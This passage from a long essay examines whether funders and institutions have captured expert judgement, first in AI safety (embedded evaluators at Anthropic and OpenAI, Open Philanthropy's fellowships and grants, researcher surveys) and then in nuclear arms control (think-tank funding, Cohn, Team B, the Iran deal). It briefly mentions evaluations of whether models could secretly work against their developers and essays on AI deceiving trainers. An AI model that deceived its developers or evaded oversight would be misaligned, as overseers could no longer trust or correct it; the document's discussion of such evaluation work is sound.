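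Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, came from outside the AI safety community. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' letter opposed such arrangements. An evaluator from outside the community may therefore have a stronger financial reason to be lenient than one with close ties to it.

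Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to these publicly. METR's assessment published in November was a separate project that had begun before the pledge.

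OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table shows how much the arrangements differ.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
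| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during one large training run | A second study awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
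| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR, though not yet with its other evaluators, while OpenAI has not kept its promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but called their access "nothing like employee level". The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, described METR's project as "extremely narrow" but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step. OpenAI presents the agreements as the first phase.

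Narrow access also limits what evaluators can find out. Someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have concluded that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. METR saw from the internal models that progress was still accelerating, which an outsider could not have discovered, however independent.

Yet embedding evaluators strengthens almost every channel of cultural capture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else, because the team has to protect secrets. The six evaluators will therefore discuss their hardest questions mostly with one another and with the people they are evaluating. The companies have also considered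 barring anyone embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time. That would help prevent leaks but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that one company's normal practice is unusually risky.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is imperfect, as Anthropic admits. Supervisors at the New York Fed deferred to banks despite having legal powers that METR lacks. A law guaranteeing access would free evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back, but it would not stop them from making friends there. Rotating evaluators between companies would help with that, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

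## The charge that funders and a movement shaped AI safety expertise

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI. Lazzaro (2023) recounts in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Schumer's three chief allies on the subject, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for House and Senate committees that were helping to develop AI rules.

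### How the fellowship works

Open Philanthropy started the programme itself. In 2021 it invited applications from people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. It offered to train them for a few weeks, help them find a host in Washington and fund them for six or twelve months. Those who went to Congress could expect to brief members, prepare hearings and draft legislation. A 1970 federal law lets nonprofits pay for staff this way, and older fellowships, including one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), had done so for years. In 2019, 100 congressional offices wanted one of AAAS's 30 fellows.

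For 2022, Open Philanthropy provided $2,869,940 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each including the cost of running the programme. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. The programme then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, led by Remco Zwetsloot, who had run the programme from the beginning.

Lazzaro calls this influence covert. That seems too strong, since Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship, and its grants database names the 2022 fellows and their hosts. But a voter who wrote to a senator about AI would probably not have known that a foundation was paying the aide who read the letter.

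### One story, two accusations

Politico described the fellows as close to a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". It said critics feared this focus would distract Congress from rules that would restrain AI companies sooner. Politico therefore accused the fellows both of having a movement's priorities and of being useful to the companies.

Critics who object to the movement's priorities are alleging epistemic capture. They argue that a donor who fears catastrophe has chosen the advisers, so Congress hears a lot about catastrophe and less about problems such as biased hiring software. If the objection is instead to the companies' influence, the charge is regulatory capture, with Open Philanthropy as the go-between.

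Funders do have ties to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant gave Open Philanthropy influence but no share of any profits. The Anthropic shares that Moskovitz later put into Good Ventures are a more direct financial interest.

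However, these ties don't show that the fellows helped the companies. A fellow who wanted to protect OpenAI would presumably have steered a senator away from costly rules, while one who feared catastrophe would have steered the senator towards them. Blumenthal, whose fellow had the closest link to OpenAI, wanted the government to license advanced AI. This would count against the theory that she was protecting her old employer if Sam Altman hadn't also asked for licences. Judging her influence would require knowing what she advised and whether Blumenthal held the same view before she arrived.

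Readers inside the movement noticed the two accusations straight away. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a thread on effective altruism's online forum, the opening post separates the suggestion that fellows might sympathise with big AI companies from the suggestion that they care about the wrong risks. One reply describes how the two could be connected. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had written that many of the movement's institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because that could lose them influence. If she is right, ties to companies have changed what the movement pays for. But she is an advocate whose own cause missed out on the money, and the funders may simply have thought such campaigns wouldn't work.

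### The Examiner's account and Horizon's reply

In November 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also placed fellows in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recruited some.

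The article focuses on export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow who supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

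Even if the fellow did help, Banks might have introduced the same bill without her. As the Examiner acknowledges, national security hawks want export controls for their own reasons, and Banks's office was already writing letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's business in China. Comparing Banks with hawkish senators who never hosted a fellow would reveal more about the fellow's influence than the bill alone does.

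Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. But export controls are an odd example of industry influence, because they reduce Nvidia's sales, and Altman has argued that American firms aren't short of high-end chips. The article's evidence fits a movement with a policy agenda much better than an industry protecting itself.

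Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves fellows' work to their hosts. Zwetsloot had given a longer answer two years earlier in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start. Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. He also said fellows who had worked at AI companies were sometimes quite critical of them because of what they had seen there. One fellow he cited as a success had helped run the government's free COVID test programme, which had nothing to do with AI catastrophe.

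These replies are persuasive against the charge that donors tell fellows what to say, but less so against the charge that fellows are selected for their views. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy asked for people interested in "long-term societal impacts", a criterion that favours one view of what matters about AI, though not a political ideology. Horizon may have used different criteria since.

Horizon doesn't seem to select fellows very strictly for their views. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against burdensome regulation. Effective altruism's website advertises the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* to people seeking AI safety careers, but Rutgers, a public university in New Jersey, also lists the fellowship on a job board. An investigator could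 learn a good deal by using old application forms to compare what successful and unsuccessful applicants believed about AI before any training at Horizon.

Horizon also says that it has many donors across the political spectrum. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent organisation. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, the institute received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program in 2024. Both pass on other people's money, so the filings don't show who originally gave it, how many donors there were, or whether they know one another.

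### Think tanks and a campaign for conservatives

Open Philanthropy's funding in Washington went beyond the fellowships. In October 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* traced the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's funding to Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. But Eric Gastfriend, the entrepreneur who co-founded another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was paying for it entirely himself.

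In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported on Humans First, a campaign that had tried to rally President Trump's supporters against dangerous AI. The campaign grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. Amy Kremer, a pro-Trump activist involved in the campaign, told the newspaper that the collaboration failed because the left and the right work so differently.

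Humans First tried to persuade the public, so it provides little evidence about how experts reached their views. It is more relevant to the accusation that this network serves AI companies. In a press release, Kremer attacked "Big Tech billionaires" for wanting unfettered freedom to develop AI, and a donor who wanted above all to protect his Anthropic shares would have had little reason to support that message.

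### Forums, forecasts, research and prizes

The most detailed academic account of how the movement formed a field is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one epistemic community. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and takes a job at an AI company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums. Most of the people who have advised her agree with one another, though nobody has paid her to change her mind.

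Ahmed and her colleagues studied four places where the community makes and spreads knowledge:

- web forums and career advice, through which newcomers meet people and learn which jobs the community values;
- forecasting of when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do;
- AI safety research, some of which circulates on the community's own forums;
- prize competitions, in which a sponsor pays for answers to questions it has chosen.

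These activities support one another. For example, a forecast that advanced AI is ten years away gives a student a reason to change careers, and she may later enter a competition for better forecasts. Funding can speed up every step. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made grants to many of the community's organisations. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt.

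*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes its method as ethnography, the close observation of a group's habits. The researchers observed forums, forecasting platforms and competitions, and found close networks, shared jargon and a risk of intellectual monoculture. These observations are good evidence of how ideas spread. But the researchers chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't show whether AI safety is more closed than, for example, academic economics, where students also read the same books and take career advice from people who already accept the field's ideas. They also didn't test whether any of the community's claims about AI are false.

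Ahmed and her colleagues argue that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the community's claims. That is reasonable where a claim rests mainly on trust, and they found that its members rely heavily on reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* therefore recommends that researchers publish their materials, so that outsiders can challenge their claims without joining the community.

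Other work suggests that the isolation is real but mutual. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination, tend to work within their own fields, with few links between the two. Effective altruism has heavily influenced the direction of AI safety, but it can't fully explain the division, because ethics researchers also keep to themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

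### Complaints from inside the movement

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a very long criticism of their own movement. They complained that the movement was too homogeneous and insular, and that a few rich donors had too much power over it. They wanted its organisations to find other sources of money and to listen more to outside experts. They stayed anonymous because they thought people who criticised the movement openly could lose their careers and any chance of future funding.

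If the anonymous critics were right, the movement's apparent agreement partly reflects fear. But an anonymous statement can't show how many people felt the same way, or whether funders had punished anyone. The post also drew much discussion on the movement's main forum, which would be unexpected in a community that suppresses criticism. The critics might answer that discussing a complaint doesn't necessarily change who gets funding.

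A writer on the forum raised a different worry in 2026. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees have become rich too. Much of this money may go to AI safety organisations, including some that judge Anthropic. The writer thinks the donors will tend to prefer work compatible with the company's survival, such as tests that support its voluntary safety policy, over the work of groups that want to stop the company. The organisations that donors liked would then grow faster, much as in Holman and Bruner's selection model.

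The same writer listed several reasons why this might not happen:

- governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union are paying for more safety work;
- foundations outside the movement, including Templeton, Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund AI safety or governance;
- Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and some may support the company's critics;
- the movement's funders may already have good rules on conflicts of interest.

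In this version, the money would come from a company's success but reach the experts through sincere donors, so the charge would combine regulatory and epistemic capture. A weak point in the argument is the writer's definition of capture, which covers any organisation whose funding reduces its *capacity* to publish findings that would hurt the funder, whether or not it has such findings. Almost every charity with a large donor would meet that definition.

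The writer made predictions, which people who allege capture rarely do. If the worry is justified, within five years money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. METR should also grow more slowly than evaluators friendlier to Anthropic, unless it finds other funding. METR's recent fundraising doesn't look like the start of a funding shortage, but the five-year period has only just begun.

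Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay competition on AI risk also gives some evidence of how it responds to people who disagree with it. It awarded $225,000 to six entries. One winner argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Another disputed one of the field's central fears, arguing that an AI system was less than 1% likely to deceive its trainers by default. A funder that wanted only confirmation would not have paid for these essays. But a one-off prize doesn't provide the salary a sceptic would need to spend ten years developing an objection. A better test would be how many of the funder's long-term grants have gone to researchers who think the danger is small.

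### Who pays for AI safety now

Nobody publishes a complete account of AI safety funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one of the more careful attempts at one, is a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, with a source for each. It includes about $764 million in grants with a named recipient and amount.

| Period | Itemised grants | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–19 | $128 million | Open Philanthropy |
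| 2020–21 | about $59 million | Philanthropic funders |
| 2022–23 | $242 million | Several philanthropic funds, then governments |
| 2024 to June 2026 | $335 million | Governments |

Open Philanthropy dominated the early years. Three of its grants, to OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a centre at Berkeley, total about $91 million, or roughly 70% of the itemised money for 2014–19. The dataset's compiler says government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million and another British agency, ARIA, for $74 million. Including the Canadian, Australian and American programmes the compiler lists, governments provided at least $309 million, about 40% of the total since 2014. So private donors, including Open Philanthropy, provided at most about 60% of the itemised grants.

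Open Philanthropy's share of all funding may well be higher than these figures suggest, because the list of itemised grants is incomplete. By its own annual totals, it spent $81.7 million on technical safety research in 2021, more than the dataset's itemised grants from all funders for 2020 and 2021 combined. The shift towards government funding is probably real, given the size of the new programmes, but its timing and extent are uncertain. The figures also leave out what AI companies pay their own safety staff.

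Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has reorganised its grants into 13 funds that other donors can join. This might make the movement less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. It could also lead more donors to rely on the same grantmakers' judgement, so there would be fewer independent opinions behind the money than the number of donors would suggest.

New funders may also repeat the old funder's priorities. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which reports experts' views on research with human participants, notes that past grants mainly supported technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its examples are grant programmes from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, so a company and a government both chose the kind of work that philanthropists already favoured. Cost could be part of the reason, since a computational paper can cost less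 than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands.

Publications on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, grew from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although the field had received only about $1 million in the dataset's itemised grants. These figures weaken the claim that philanthropists set the research agenda. But AI companies and investors supported much of this work, so other funders may still have set it.

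### Do outsiders agree?

If the movement's money had created the belief that AI could be catastrophic, experts it never paid should mostly reject that belief. The worry is older than the money. In 1960, half a century before Open Philanthropy existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines would bring the catastrophe of their dominance "nearer and nearer", in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. But funding from a rich supporter can still explain why an old idea is popular now.

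Geoffrey Hinton's case is good evidence against the charge. Google employed him until 2023, when he left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had little to gain from a donor's approval, and he said that progress in the models had changed his mind.

Yoshua Bengio was not entirely outside the network. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to his institute in Montreal for safety research, and it later helped fund LawZero, the nonprofit he started in 2025. But by his own account he began to take the danger seriously only after ChatGPT appeared, more than five years after the first grant, which makes it less likely that the grant changed his mind.

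Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio can't settle the matter by themselves, especially as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks such fears are misplaced. Surveys are better evidence because they don't select respondents for their opinions. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences about the long-run effects of machines that could outperform humans at every task. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers from a wider range of conferences, and the median was again 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

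By these figures, serious concern about AI is common well beyond the movement. The median also didn't rise between 2016 and 2023, when Open Philanthropy's spending on the subject grew enormously, so the money doesn't seem to have changed the beliefs of ordinary AI researchers much. However, only about 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded, and worried ones may have been more willing to do so. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, had also received grants from Open Philanthropy.

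People inside the field are much more pessimistic. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk two questions about the chance that AI would drastically reduce the value of the future. Forty-four replied, and their median answers were 20% and 30%. His questions differed from Grace's, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

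Self-selection could explain the gap, as in the example of the solar storm researchers. Specialists might also be more worried because they know more. Either way, an official who hears only from these specialists will probably hear a higher estimate than a typical AI researcher would give. Neither group has a track record of predicting events of this kind, so the typical researcher isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

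Calls for stricter rules from employees of AI companies are weaker evidence against the charge than they might seem. Many of these employees understand the technology as well as anyone, and they risk annoying their employers. But companies such as Anthropic have recruited from the movement for years, so some of these employees may have brought their concerns with them.

### Did the vocabulary reach them too?

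A critic could object that Grace's respondents weren't independent. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller, and by 2016 many AI researchers would have heard its argument. The surveys also presented the idea of extinction to people who might never have raised it themselves. On this view, the outsiders agree because they had already encountered the community's language.

In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic concept in AI safety which holds that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Most of the experts therefore agreed that researchers should be concerned without having learned the field's standard argument for concern, at least under its usual name.

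The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with the field's concepts. This could be because the arguments are good and persuade those who study them, because only people who were already worried read them, or because the vocabulary makes a weak argument sound strong. To separate these explanations, someone could give a random half of a group of AI researchers the arguments and the best replies to them, then ask the whole group about the risk.

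The objection also rules out too much evidence if critics push it far enough. Nearly every AI researcher has now heard that AI might be dangerous. If hearing the idea disqualifies a researcher's opinion, almost no expert, worried or sceptical, could count as evidence about whether the fear is reasonable.

### The first funder

Defenders of Open Philanthropy reply more simply that somebody has to pay for early work on a neglected danger, and only people who already take the danger seriously will do it. The history supports them. In 2015 Open Philanthropy spent $1.19 million on technical AI safety, a modest sum that helped make it the field's first big donor. Governments put in serious money only after ChatGPT was released, and by then there were researchers with years of experience in the subject who could staff the new institutes. Private foundations have paid for much of the independent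 work on nuclear weapons policy for similar reasons.

This is a good defence of starting the field, but it leaves open how long one donor should have remained dominant, and why a donor who knew she was nearly alone didn't pay more people to look for her mistakes. A conscientious first funder might, for instance, have set aside a tenth of her budget for researchers who thought the danger was exaggerated.

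The first funder's choices can also continue to shape the field after its share of the funding falls. Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to found CSET in 2019. Zwetsloot helped launch it, and while recruiting there he saw how hard it was for technical people to get into policy, which gave him the idea for the fellowship. Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, later sat on Horizon's advisory board and became head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that takes Horizon fellows. If Coefficient Giving made no more grants, these people would keep their jobs and their expertise. An official who wanted a second opinion on AI would still need to find out which available advisers had entered the field by another route.

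## The three charges against arms control experts

Governments put serious money into AI safety only after a movement had started the field, whereas with nuclear weapons, governments came first. Weapons makers also fund some arms control experts, as do private foundations that want fewer weapons. A critic could therefore claim that governments, weapons makers or foundations have captured the experts, and these groups want different things.

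### Who pays the nuclear experts

The most direct study of this money is *No such thing as a free donation?*, published in *International Relations* in December 2022. Egeland and Pelopidas summarise their work in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*. They looked up who funded 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security, and interviewed analysts and grant managers. All 45 think tanks acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear weapons, from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or from both.

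The interviewees described three ways funders affect the work. Outright censorship is rare, though one analyst said that a major funder had intervened and ended an entire project. In Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023), a former employee of another think tank recalls that the organization went bankrupt when a government protected by another country's nuclear weapons abruptly withdrew its funding. He was sure the reasons were political.

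Self-censorship is much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. A grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapon systems was "not that interested in the research and analysis" that recipients produce, but hoped they would think twice before saying anything that might harm the company.

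Egeland and Pelopidas think the third way matters most. Funders decide which topics and institutes get money, and think tanks hire people who already agree with the funders. Pelopidas called this "perspective filtering" at a panel recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025). Drug companies' money changed cardiology even though the cardiologists they favoured believed what they wrote. So the common defence of think tanks, that their analysts believe what they write, does not rule out influence by funders.

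The admissions of self-censorship are the best evidence in the study, because analysts gain little by confessing that they hold back. The figure of 45 out of 45 is weaker evidence, because every think tank in the sample takes such money and there are none without it for comparison. Most also don't disclose the size of the donations, and the definition seems broad enough to include a small grant from almost any American ally. Pelopidas told the panel that these think tanks mostly recommend small adjustments, although the United States and Russia cut their arsenals drastically after the mid-1980s. Their funding could explain this caution, but so could a belief that such cuts were possible only because the Cold War was ending.

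Pelopidas's research programme refuses money from both weapons makers and disarmament campaigners. He came to the question with a view, however, having already argued in *Nuclear Weapons Scholarship as a Case of Self-Censorship in Security Studies* that the field is particularly prone to self-censorship. According to Responsible Statecraft, the study advises readers to treat think tanks that accept large donations from interested parties as public relations operations. In their own essay, Egeland and Pelopidas say that they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks and worry mainly about the makeup of the whole field. The evidence supports the essay better than the advice. Researchers who examined 12 think tanks that took money from nuclear weapons companies conceded in Responsible Statecraft (2021) that they did not know how the money had influenced the work.

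The other speakers on the panel added qualifications. Estefanía Terán Valdez described a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries and said that how funders give money matters more than who they are. Analysts can choose their own questions when they have long-term general support rather than short contracts for single projects. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years at a conservative foundation, said that a think tank's funding was relevant to its credibility but did not settle it. He also recalled that his foundation asked applicants who else supported them, and that staff were reassured to see other foundations on the list. A long list of donors may therefore reflect only a few independent judgements.

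### When the customer is also the regulator

The airlines in Stigler's account wanted the state to keep out competitors so they could charge passengers more. A company that makes nuclear missiles mainly needs the government, its only customer, to keep buying them. The government also decides how many missiles the country needs and whether to sign a treaty limiting them. Stigler's point about small groups still applies, since the company would lose far more from a treaty that cancelled its missile than any one taxpayer would save.

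But a treaty regulates the state, in particular its defence ministry and armed forces. They also put far more money into the debate than defence companies do. The Quincy Institute, which favours a less military foreign policy, counted about five years of donations to leading US foreign policy think tanks and found $35 million from defence companies, $110 million from foreign governments and $1.5 billion from the US government, mostly from the Department of Defense. These totals don't show how much of the money paid for work on nuclear weapons or how evenly the think tanks shared it.

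Unlike an airline, a defence ministry serves a government that voters may have elected. That government may believe that deterrence keeps the country safe, and most voters may agree. In that case, the alleged captor has a better claim than its critics to say what the public interest is, which makes Carpenter and Moss's first standard of proof very hard to meet.

A narrower complaint is easier to defend. Legislators are supposed to check the ministry, but they can't do this properly if its money determines which experts they hear from. A critic could show that a legislature had heard too narrow a range of advice without first proving that deterrence is a mistake.

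### Learning to talk like a defence intellectual

Carol Cohn changed the way she thought about nuclear weapons without anyone paying her to. In the 1980s she spent two weeks in a summer programme, listening to men calmly discuss nuclear war, and then stayed on at a university centre for defence technology and arms control. She attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students throughout their training. She wanted to know how the reasoning of "sane men of goodwill" could lead to results she considered irrational and immoral.

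Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, concluded that much of the answer lay in their language, which she called "technostrategic". Analysts said "collateral damage" when they meant dead civilians. She found that they had no word for peace, and the closest term was "strategic stability", which describes a balance between weapons. The title refers to the sexual imagery in their talk. The essay by IGCC (2025) describes the language as both euphemistic and chauvinistic. IGCC is the University of California institute that held the conference where an early version of Cohn's paper appeared.

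When Cohn asked a question in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or naive, even when the question was well informed. So she learned to use their terms. She found she could then discuss how many missiles would survive an attack but could no longer say what worried her, because the vocabulary described what happened to weapons rather than to people. She noticed that the more she spoke this way, the less nuclear war frightened her.

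Cohn arrived as a critic, so perspective filtering can't explain the change in her. This makes her testimony more informative than that of an analyst who had always favoured deterrence. But she was one person at one centre, and she may have grown calmer partly because she learned reassuring facts. Surgeons also use unemotional language, and it probably helps them work. A researcher could separate the effect of the words from that of the facts by describing the same war plan in technical terms to one random group and in plain English to another, then comparing what the two groups recommend.

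Cohn's account fits Kwak's ideas about identity and status well, since she adopted the insiders' way of speaking so that they would take her seriously. It's much harder to name a captor. Weapons makers and defence ministries may benefit when experts can discuss nuclear war without distress, but Cohn doesn't show that either created the language for that purpose.

### Team B and the opposite accusation

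In 1976 a group of outsiders accused the CIA's analysts of being too relaxed about the Soviet Union. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, had agreed to let outside teams examine the same secret evidence as his staff. The team that studied Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (CIA, 1976), accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", among other things. The CIA's reply, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, explains the term as the assumption that other countries' military decisions come from the same factors, aspirations and values as American ones.

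American analysts tended to want a balance in which neither side could gain by attacking first. Team B thought they had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders, whom most of them had never met, wanted the same. In its view, those leaders thought offensively and hoped to be able to win a war. If Team B was right, the analysts had projected their own outlook onto the people they were watching, whereas in cultural capture as usually understood they would have absorbed those people's outlook.

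Cohn's and Team B's criticisms could both be correct, since experts might be too comfortable with nuclear weapons and too trusting of Moscow. But Team B's estimates did poorly when they could later be checked against a count. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. By that reasoning, failing to find the system could never have shown that it didn't exist.

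Team B also complained that the CIA was still using a figure for the Soviet military budget that was half the true one. But a larger budget can mean that each tank cost more than analysts had thought, rather than that there were more tanks. According to the Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, which is hostile to Team B, Soviet military production had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s.

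People still disagree about whether Team B was right about Soviet intentions. A defender quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Team B* admits that the panel made mistakes but claims that Russian sources have since proved it "fundamentally correct on all the key issues." The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American analysts still make some of the errors Team B identified. Team B overestimated the number of Soviet bombers, but it could still have been right about mirror-imaging, since Soviet generals could have planned to win a nuclear war with fewer aircraft than it expected.

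In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that Team B represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of producing new ones. The committee also thought the official estimates needed improvement. Kwak suggests that an agency could employ a devil's advocate to challenge a shared outlook. Team B played that role, and its history suggests that whoever chooses the critics should choose several who disagree with one another.

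### Ploughshares and the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation that wants to eliminate nuclear weapons, had spent years working for such an agreement. Its annual report, quoted by InfluenceWatch, describes a "five-year, $12 million campaign". In *REVEALED*, the columnist Eli Lake (2016), who obtained internal emails, dates the campaign's start to 2011, before the real negotiations began.

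An Associated Press report, published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Group that helped sell Iran nuke deal also funded media*, lists some of the grants in the fund's 2015 annual report.

| Recipient | Grant |
|---|---|
| J Street, a liberal Jewish advocacy group | $576,500 |
| Arms Control Association | $282,500 |
| National Iranian American Council | over $281,000 |
| Brookings Institution | $225,000 |
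| Atlantic Council | $182,500 |
| NPR, the public radio network | $100,000 |
| Princeton University, to support a former Iranian nuclear spokesman's work | $70,000 |

Two advocacy groups, J Street and the National Iranian American Council, received about half of this $1.7 million. The money for Brookings, the Atlantic Council and the Arms Control Association also covered nuclear work unrelated to Iran.

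In May 2016 The New York Times Magazine profiled Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser to President Obama. Rhodes named Ploughshares among the outside groups the White House had used to carry its message. The journalist, David Samuels, asked him about the "freshly minted experts" who had argued for the Iran nuclear deal in the press. "We created an echo chamber," Rhodes replied. "They were saying things that validated what we had given them to say."

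Critics used the remark to support two different accusations. Michael Rubin of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told a House committee that the administration had crafted a false narrative to sell the deal (Rubin 2016, *How White House Spin Undercuts US National Security*). Others blamed the donor, Ploughshares. The Hudson Institute's *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo Chamber* says that the fund paid other groups to keep everyone on message. Omri Ceren of The Israel Project, an advocacy group, called it a key funding hub for an echo chamber built to mislead, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Deal Opponent's Tweetstorm Brilliantly Exposes Iran Echo Chamber*.

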